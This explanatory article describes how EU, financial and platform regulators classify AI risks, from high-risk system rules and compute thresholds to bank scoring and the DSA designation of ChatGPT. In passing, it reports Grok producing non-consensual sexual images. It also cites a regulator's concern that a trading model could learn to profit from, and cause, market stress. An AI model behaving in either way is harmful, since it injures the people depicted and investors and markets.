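# How regulators classify AI risks: harm to a person's life and body, systemic risk and national security

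## Three kinds of harm and the terms the laws use

The European Union, South Korea, China and several US states regulate how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Lawmakers classify the harms that AI can do, and the type of harm determines what a company must do, how much it must disclose and which authority it answers to.

Three kinds of harm recur in how regulators classify AI risks. The most familiar is individual safety harm, which means death, injury or damage to health that identifiable people suffer because of a particular AI system or use. For example, a hospital's diagnostic tool misreads a scan, and a patient goes without the treatment she needed. Anyone looking into the case can identify the patient, the hospital and the product.

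Systemic risk, in the general sense, is the risk that harm spreads through a whole market, sector or society. Suppose several hundred firms run their customer service, fraud checks and hiring on one company's AI model, and an update breaks it. Each firm may lose little, but these systems fail at all of them on the same morning. The term comes from finance, where it means the breakdown of the financial system rather than of one bank. The EU's AI Act gives it a narrower meaning that covers only the most capable models.

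A national-security risk is a threat to a state's defence, territory, critical infrastructure or political order. For example, a model could help an attacker find a way into the computers that control a power grid. The attacker intends the damage, whereas nobody intended the harm from the misread scan or the broken update.

The attack on the grid also shows that these kinds of harm are hard to separate in practice. If the power fails and a patient on a ventilator dies, that is an individual harm. If payments and water pumps stop across a region, the harm is also systemic. In both cases, the state's infrastructure has been attacked, which makes it a matter of national security too. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers both a person's death and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

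Small harms can also add up. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a biased language model used by hundreds of applications, so that the same bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Each rejected applicant has an individual complaint. The paper distinguishes simple aggregation, where the total harm is the sum of many individual injuries, from collective harm, where an institution stops performing its function and the damage exceeds that sum. Its real-world example is Grok, the chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X. Each image has an identifiable victim, but the paper treats the episode as a nearly perfect example of systemic risk because the platform multiplied what the model produced. When individual harms become a collective one is a matter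 of judgement, and lawmakers have judged it differently.

"Systemic risk" means different things in different classifications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the scientific evidence for policymakers, uses the term for effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. It classes cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control (people no longer being able to direct or stop an AI system) as a malfunction. But the European Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The classifications differ because "malicious use" and "malfunction" are causes of harm, while the EU's category depends on how far the harm can spread.

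Another scheme, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts harms by who or what is harmed: people, an organisation or an ecosystem. *Navigating the NIST AI*, by the compliance firm Hyperproof, quotes NIST's definition of individual harm, which is much broader than injury and covers civil liberties and economic opportunity as well as physical and psychological safety. Many AI laws also group rights with health, so losing a job opportunity can fall into the same legal category as losing a limb.

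### Models and systems

Much of the law discussed below depends on the distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture is the arrangement of calculations that uses them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. RTR, the Austrian regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, describes the EU position the same way, saying that a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

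The EU also uses the term general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. Under Recital 100 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, a system that contains such a model is a general-purpose AI system if it can itself serve a variety of purposes (European Commission, *Recital 100*). A general chatbot would qualify, but a tool that uses the same model only to summarise X-ray reports presumably would not. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, have no category of their own. The European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and usually have an interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply to it.

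Sun and colleagues found more definitions of "AI system" and related terms (83) than of "AI model" (43) in their review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "GPAI model", but not "AI model" on its own.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it has mattered in real disputes. Sun and colleagues recount the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault in the system because it found that the components around the model had drawn the material out of it. In Italy, the data-protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it, and let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system but could not remove the personal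 data, which may well have stayed in the model.

The same distinction explains why lawmakers usually address individual harm by regulating how AI is used, and large-scale harm by regulating the model. How dangerous an image-recognition model is to a person's health depends almost entirely on how it is used. The same model can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and an error matters to a patient only when it is looking for tumours. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the institute is now revising, points out that organisations developing an AI system often lack information about how others may use it. So it makes sense to classify the use, and to put duties on the company that sells the product for that purpose and on the hospital that runs it.

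A general-purpose model has no single use to classify. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and low-risk groups. General-purpose models could fall into all three, and legislators eventually wrote a separate chapter for them. There are two practical reasons to regulate the model itself. First, a flaw in the model passes into every product that contains it. A firm using the model in its product can't see failures at other firms or fix their common cause, but the developer might be able to. Second, an attacker doesn't care about the purpose stated in the instructions for use, and what he can do with a model depends on its capabilities and safeguards.

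This division of labour is convenient but has gaps. Hacker and colleagues argue that a small AI system embedded in critical infrastructure may carry more systemic risk than a very large model that is barely used. They also describe failures that no single model causes. For example, when banks or trading firms use different models with similar training data, the models can err in the same direction during a crisis and make market swings larger. A regulator who examines each model separately could approve all of them without detecting this risk.

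### How to measure a risk

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and NIST's definition is nearly the same. Severity is how bad the harm is for those who suffer it. Risk engineers often multiply probability by severity, and by this measure a frequent minor injury and a rare fatal one can be equal risks.

Estimating risk from past cases works reasonably well for individual harm, since a hospital can count misread scans. The public record of such cases is also growing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which has entries up to the end of August 2026 and covers harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for an AI-assisted attack that blacks out a country, so its probability can't be estimated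 in the same way. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

Scale and reach also matter once harm can spread. Scale is how many people, or how much property, the harm affects. Reach is how many people, firms or products a model or system touches before anything has gone wrong. A chatbot with a hundred million users has enormous reach even if it has never hurt anyone. A regulator can establish its reach from user numbers, but can only estimate the scale of a harm until it happens.

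Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm. Death is irreversible, but a bank can reopen a loan application that its software wrongly refused. Under the AI Act, disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that engineers repair by evening might not qualify under that heading. If an AI malfunction caused the blackout and a patient died as a result, the incident would qualify because of the death, since the definition includes indirect harm.

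Hacker and colleagues' criteria for systemic risk include scale, irreversibility, collective harm and complexity. A system is complex in their sense if its parts depend on one another so closely that a small fault can cascade, and nobody can predict the outcome by studying the parts separately. Complexity is probably the hardest of the criteria to quantify, and lawmakers who want a clear rule tend to look for something they can count.

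### Training compute

They have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations used to train a model. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.) The totals are so large that laws give them as powers of ten. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros, as one part of the test for whether a model is general-purpose. The other part concerns what the model can generate, such as language.

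For language models of the usual design there is a simple approximation:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads during training. For each token, the computer runs the model to get a prediction (the forward pass), then works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction (the backward pass). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the factor of 6 covers both passes. The forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many.

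The formula gives only an estimate. According to *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), it ignores the operations of the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, so the real total is somewhat higher. The result also depends on which parameters you count. Of the two studies that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* compares, one left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens and their positions into numbers, and the other included them. Two people could therefore apply the formula correctly to the same model and get different answers, although the gap shrinks as models grow.

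A smaller model trained on more text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less, so the compute figure doesn't determine the model's size, let alone what it can do or who will use it. It appeals to lawmakers because developers can calculate it from the training plan, before the model exists.

### Four questions for any AI law

Laws that share a vocabulary can still do quite different things, and four questions bring the differences out.

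1. Whose harm counts?
2. What does the law classify: a use, a system, a model or a company?
3. By what measure?
4. Who decides?

Classifying rules by whose harm they address separates those that protect a patient from those that protect the market or the state. It also identifies cases in between, such as a law that covers individual deaths only when enough people die.

Who has duties under an AI law depends on what the law classifies. A law that classifies uses of AI might place duties on a hospital and its supplier, while one that classifies models places them on the developer, who may never have heard of the hospital. Some rules classify companies instead, for example by size, so the same model could be covered at one firm but not at another.

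Hacker and colleagues list several measures a law could use to set a threshold: training compute, a minimum score on capability tests, a release date, or the size of the provider. There can be good practical reasons for a threshold, such as sparing small firms or giving everyone a clear line. But they stress that it only determines which models the law covers, and is not evidence that the models below it are harmless. They think the AI Act confuses coverage with risk, because its wording implies that only the most advanced models can pose systemic risk.

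The last question is partly about who decides what is regulated. A legislature can set a numerical threshold in the statute and leave each company to check whether it applies to them. It can attach a presumption to the threshold, which is a legal conclusion that holds automatically once a model passes the threshold, unless the company disproves it. Or it can leave the matter to designation, in which a regulator decides case by case whether a particular company, platform or model belongs in the regulated category. A regulator with that power can designate a dangerous model that falls below every numerical threshold, but only if someone notices the model first.

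## Banks and online platforms: where the idea of systemic risk was first put into rules

Financial regulators had been using the term "systemic risk" for decades before lawmakers applied it to AI. Hacker and colleagues trace its use in policy back to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, and by 1998 the EU had a directive meant to reduce systemic risk in payment and securities settlement systems. The term became common in EU financial law after the 2008 financial crisis. When the EU later regulated large online platforms, it used the same term for quite different harms.

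### What the term means in finance

In one of the most cited definitions, George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott describe systemic risk as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". A bank can fail and wipe out its shareholders without a systemic breakdown, as long as the other banks keep lending and handling payments.

Hacker and colleagues attribute a second definition to the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, though its wording seems to go back to Kaufman's own work in the 1990s. It describes how the breakdown happens. One event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets, and the losses accumulate. This is usually called contagion. Suppose Bank A has borrowed from Bank B and can't repay. B writes off the loan and is now too weak to repay Bank C, which has lenders of its own. In the 1930s, local bank failures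 in the United States set off cascades like this across the financial system.

Banks can also get into trouble together without owing each other anything. If they all hold the same kind of mortgage and house prices fall, they all lose money at once. This is called common exposure, and it is less like a chain. In a crisis, common exposure and chains of losses tend to occur together, because banks that are short of cash sell the same assets, which lowers the price further and causes losses for everyone else who holds them.

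The legal definition, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), leaves the mechanism open, so it can cover both. The regulation set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the EU's financial system as a whole. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the real economy (roughly, everything outside finance) and for the functioning of the EU's internal market. Since a 2019 amendment, the economy in question can be that of a single member state. The definition sets no minimum size and treats every type of financial firm, market and infrastructure as potentially important to the system "to some degree".

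This definition concerns economic function. The test does not include injury or death, although people do suffer when banks stop lending. Hacker and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for departing from this tradition, in which the danger comes from how the parts of a system interact.

### How regulators score a bank

Supervisors can't tell from a definition like that which banks to worry about. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has a method for identifying global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the ones whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes the resulting list every year. It published the first in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

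The method measures only the severity of a bank's failure, meaning the damage it would cause, and leaves out its probability, although risk is usually defined as a combination of the two. A very cautious bank can therefore be at the top of the list. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* states this explicitly and tells supervisors to ignore a bank's riskiness even when they adjust a score by hand.

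The Committee uses thirteen indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20% of the total. For each indicator, the calculation is

indicator score = (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

so a bank with 3% of the sample's total gets 300 points. The sample includes the 75 largest banks in the world plus some that supervisors add. An invented bank shows how the scores combine:

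| Category | Indicators, with their weight in the final score | Invented bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | 250 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims (10%) and liabilities (10%) outside the home country | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, securities outstanding (6.67% each) | 120 |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) | 700, cut to 500 |
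| Complexity | Derivatives traded off-exchange, assets without a clear market price, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | 80 |

At the end of 2024, the banks in the sample had total exposures of €112,282 billion, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. If our bank has exposures of €2,807 billion, its share is 2.5%, which gives a size score of 250 points.

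The substitutability category measures how hard it would be for customers to get the same service elsewhere. Our bank handles many payments and scores 700, but the Committee caps scores in this category at 500. It introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody or underwriting.

The final score is the average of the five category scores, (250 + 150 + 120 + 500 + 80) ÷ 5 = 220. This is above the cut-off of 130, so the bank is a G-SIB. Scores from 130 to 229 fall in the lowest bucket, where a bank must hold extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Without the cap, the score would be 260, which falls in the next bucket, where the requirement is 1.5%.

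A score of 130 means that a bank has an average share of 1.3% of the sample's activity. The cut-off has stayed the same since the end of 2012, but the amount of activity needed to reach it has risen as the banks have grown. A bank needed about €862 billion in exposures to have 1.3% of the total in 2013, and about €1,460 billion by the end of 2024. Because scores are based on shares, they would not change if every bank doubled in size.

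Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below 130 to the list. The Committee wants this to be rare, and it asks a bank's home supervisor for more evidence to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, presumably because home supervisors are tempted to be lenient. The FSB and national authorities take the final decision. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that the 2026 list has 29 banks. JPMorgan is the only one in the 2.5% bucket. The highest bucket, at 3.5%, is empty. The Committee will add further buckets if a bank's score ever rises above it, so that a bank's capital requirement keeps rising with its systemic importance.

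The method scores banks one at a time, so it is much better suited to measuring contagion from one very large bank than common exposure among small banks. Two hundred small lenders with the same bad mortgages would each score close to zero. Regulators need other tools, such as stress tests, to assess that shared risk.

### The Digital Services Act: a threshold and a list

The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses the term "systemic risk" throughout without defining it. It sets a threshold for which services are covered and lists the risks those services must assess.

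The European Commission can designate a service as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine once it reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Unlike the Basel cut-off, this threshold is absolute, and it rests on one measure rather than thirteen.

Even so, it can be hard to establish whether a platform has 45 million users. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a dispute over Stripchat, an adult webcam site. Its owner, Technius, reported about 31 million users after removing 49% of visitors as people who had looked at one page and left. The Commission rejected that deduction because the underlying count had already excluded such visitors, and it designated the site based on a figure of about 62 million. Technius later recalculated the figure as about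 37 million. No EU rule prescribes a counting method, but the General Court ruled in October 2026 that the Commission may still reject a company's deduction if it gives sufficient reasons.

The DSA's list of risks falls into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and in relation to gender-based violence

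All three kinds of harm are on this list. Damage to a teenager's mental health is a harm to an individual, a distorted election is a harm to society, and public security at least overlaps with national security. The DSA treats these harms as systemic when they stem from the design, functioning or use of a service that reaches a very large number of people. A bank regulator would find this use of "systemic" odd because it doesn't require anything to break down.

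Hacker and colleagues nevertheless think that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because the DSA's list is open-ended and isn't tied to the most advanced technology. The critics they cite see this openness as a weakness because, without a core definition, political pressure and negotiation with the platforms can influence what counts as systemic. Palumbo, one of those critics, raises a constitutional concern about how much political discretion this allows, and contrasts it with finance, where regulators have relatively explicit mandates and sets of indicators.

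A designated service must assess these risks, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. But the company writes the first assessment itself and decides what it covers. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that X produced three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, even though the chatbot is built into its network. In one of the reports, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission is investigating.

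Other companies now give AI more attention in their risk assessments. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most firms treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but considered generative AI in their assessments of all harms in 2026. Google, for example, added the risks of people using AI when thinking about suicide and of people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

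### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

For some time it was unclear whether a standalone chatbot could be designated. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold. But the DSA covers platforms and search engines, and ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links, as a traditional search engine does. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should still treat ChatGPT as a search engine because of its function.

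The European Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026. Its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the three services until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web when responding to users. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of the search feature over the six months to March 2026. Search Engine Journal notes that designation isn't a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

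The reasoning depends heavily on a chatbot's features and on whether it is part of another product. Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been integrated into a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). A chatbot with as many users but no web search might not qualify as a search engine, even if it gave the same bad advice.

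It also isn't settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The user figure is for search, and many conversations don't use the web. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI has to assess the risk when someone in distress talks to ChatGPT for hours and it never runs a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that it does, because the DSA requires a company to assess its service and "related systems", and the chat function is arguably one. They note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission will be able to examine the functionalities behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which leaves the question open. The Commission will supervise the service together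 with the Irish regulator.

OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties don't fully match.

### AI as a risk to the financial system

Financial authorities have started to treat AI as a possible source of systemic risk in the original sense. The FSB's November 2024 report on AI and financial stability identified several weaknesses: dependence on a few outside suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber risk, and poor models, data and governance inside firms.

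When many banks depend on the same supplier, an outage there disrupts all of them at once, however healthy each bank is. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms said they were using AI. The three most common suppliers of models made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named. This shows some concentration, but it doesn't measure how many firms would be in trouble if one of the three had an outage, because banks can do without some AI tools, such as those that summarise meetings.

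Firms' behaviour can be correlated even without a shared supplier, because separate models with similar training data can make the same mistakes. This is another form of common exposure, in which firms share a way of making decisions. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks out for threats to the UK financial system, raised the concern that firms could misjudge the same risks in the same way, lend too much as a result, and then all correct at the same time. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. These are arguments about what could happen, and nobody has yet shown that AI caused a financial crisis.

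The Committee expected AI to help both cyber attackers and defenders, and noted that the models firms rely on can also be targets. An attacker might, for instance, tamper with a model's training data. In October 2025 the Committee also warned that share prices looked stretched for technology companies focused on AI. A sharp fall would hurt investors whether or not they use AI.

Authorities find this difficult to monitor. The FSB reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked agreed definitions and comparable data on which firms depend on which AI services, and for what.

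The EU has gone further on suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate critical technology suppliers to finance. They have to consider:

1. how far a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services
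2. how important its customers are to the financial system
3. how much financial firms rely on it for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
4. how hard it would be to replace

The criteria clearly resemble the Basel method, especially the last one. Regulators again consider what would happen if the supplier failed, and its technology doesn't have to be advanced or dangerous.

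The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data company Bloomberg, and several telecoms and consulting firms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on it. However, banks often use AI models through a cloud provider, so supervision already indirectly covers some of their dependence on these developers. The supervisors can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using its service.

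## The European Union's high-risk AI systems: harm to a person's health and safety

The EU's AI Act protects individuals mainly through its category of high-risk AI systems, whose use can harm health, safety or fundamental rights. A system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider, usually the company that develops the system, describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A high-risk AI system may therefore have very few users, unlike a very large online platform.

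High-risk classification brings heavy duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider must manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the rules and register it in an EU database. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, also has duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

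### Two routes into the category

The first route covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant laws. As the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out, a system on this route is high-risk only if it meets two conditions:

1. The system is itself a product under one of those laws, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
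2. The law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which someone other than the manufacturer checks the product before it goes on sale.

A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with household gas appliances. AI that adjusts combustion to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns a family's preferred heating times isn't one, because the worst result of its failure is a cold house or a higher bill. Harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to do ordinary things, but not purely financial loss.

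The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Most of these uses threaten a person's rights or prospects more than their body. Software that ranks job applicants is in the same legal category as software that prevents water mains from bursting.

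A provider can claim an exception for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system also has to fit at least one of these descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
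- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that converts CVs into a standard layout probably performs a narrow procedural task, but one that scores the applicants does much more than that. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them or predict their behaviour. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, expects most providers to make mistakes with this exception and warns that the profiling rule matters enormously for hiring and credit software.

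The provider makes this judgement itself, although it has a commercial interest in finding that the risk is low. It must document its reasons and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft, having a person take the final decision does not change a system's classification. Splitting the system into several smaller ones does not change it either, because the Commission would assess the combination as a whole.

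### Software that reads scans

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans. The software was trained on past scans and infers from each new one whether a tumour is present, so it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, one of the laws listed in Annex I, software with a diagnostic purpose is itself a medical device, so the company doesn't need to work out whether the software is a safety component of another product.

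The last condition is that the law requires a third-party assessment. Here the AI Act relies on medical-device law, and the European Commission notes that the Act doesn't change a product's risk profile. Medical-device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and for those classes an independent organisation called a notified body must take part in the assessment. The scan reader is therefore high-risk, and the company can't use the exception, which applies only to Annex III.

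The result would be different for an app that only books the patient's appointment. Such an app has no medical purpose, so it isn't a medical device and doesn't meet the first condition.

### Software that controls a water or power network

A city's water company might install AI that monitors the pressure in the mains and closes valves when the pressure rises too high. Annex III lists AI that providers intend as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as an example of a high-risk system. The exception almost certainly doesn't apply to the valve controller either. The Commission says the exception doesn't cover AI that controls fire alarms in data centres, because that system directly prevents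 damage to the building and harm to people, and the valve controller also directly prevents damage and harm.

The Commission treats these systems as high-risk because their failure could endanger people's lives and health and cause "appreciable disruptions in social and economic activities". If the valves fail, a burst main might injure someone and cut off water to a hospital and several thousand homes. The rule protects both individuals and the water supply as a system, but the legal test is what the software is for. Annex III sets no minimum number of customers, so software for a village waterworks is in the same category as software for a national grid.

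A test based on use captures only some of the harm that can spread through a network. For example, the Commission places software that forecasts imbalances between electricity supply and demand outside the high-risk category. It accepts that bad forecasts could mislead market participants and affect the stability of the grid, but it finds no direct link between the software and the potential harm. A financial regulator, however, would worry about exactly this kind of error, which spreads through the decisions of many separate firms.

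Some of the electricity examples are also hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about matters such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it finds anomalies for a human operator to check. Both descriptions could easily fit the same product. The second example also seems inconsistent with the Commission's view that human involvement doesn't affect classification.

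Software that only monitors a power grid's computers for intruders is also outside the category, because the Act excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The EU deals with attacks on these networks mainly through separate cybersecurity laws.

The two examples also differ in who checks the system. In Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need assessment by a notified body, so the provider of the valve controller can assess its own product, although a failure could affect far more people than one misread scan.

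### Adding new uses

The Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a set period. Under Article 7, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already on the list. To compare them, the Commission has to consider, among other things:

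- how severe the harm could be, and whether the use has already caused harm
- how many people it could affect, and whether it would hit one group especially hard
- how far people depend on the result, for instance because they can't opt out
- whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the organisation using the system
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the result

The Commission must also consider the benefits of the use and the protection other EU laws already provide. Article 7 has no weights or cut-off score like those for global banks, so the outcome depends on the Commission's judgement. The number of people affected matters when deciding whether a use belongs on the list, but not when classifying a particular system afterwards.

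Reversibility is one of Article 7's criteria for adding uses to Annex III, but it probably makes less difference than its inclusion suggests. Only harm to health, safety or fundamental rights can put a use in Annex III, and Article 7 never treats such harm as easily reversible.

The Commission reviews the list every year, but it can't create a ninth area on its own. That would take new legislation.

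### Serious incidents

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the results below. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, with a deadline that runs from when they become aware of the incident.

| Result | Invented example | Report within |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a person | A burst main kills a passer-by after the valve software fails | 10 days |
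| Serious harm to a person's health | The same accident leaves her badly injured | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A control error destroys the transformers that supply a region | 2 days |
| Breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | Hiring software discriminates against older applicants | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | A sewage-control error poisons a river | 15 days |

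A provider must report a wrecked power network sooner than a death, presumably because the damage can keep spreading while the authorities don't know about it.

Medical devices follow a different reporting procedure. If an AI system that reads medical scans contributes to a patient's death, the company that makes it reports the death under existing medical-device law. The AI Act requires the company to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

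Most reports go to national authorities, but some now go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities remain in charge of critical infrastructure and regulated products, even when the same company makes both the model and the system.

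### Later dates and draft guidelines

Most companies don't have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different part of the Act, but it presumably has little effect until systems start to count as high-risk.

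The EU's reasons for the delay were that national authorities and technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

Older systems can remain exempt from the rules for much longer. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a device before the rules apply can keep selling identical units without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

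The European Union also narrowed what the rules cover. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes now expressly doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

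The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The consultation closed on 23 June, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for adopting the final text, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published it by October. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Mondaq expects the authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

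### General chatbots

A list of uses can easily miss harm from a general chatbot. Someone in distress might talk to one regularly and get worse, and families have linked several deaths to such conversations. Emotional support isn't in any of the eight areas, and a company that sells a general chatbot doesn't present it as a medical device. The same psychological harm could count if it came from a faulty safety component in a regulated product. If the chatbot isn't high-risk, its provider has no duty under Article 73 to report a user's death, although developers of the most capable models have a separate reporting duty.

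Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples and marketing promote it. A chatbot advertised as a way to screen job applicants would therefore be high-risk, whatever its terms said. However, this applies only to uses that the Act already covers, so it doesn't help the person who talks to the chatbot at night.

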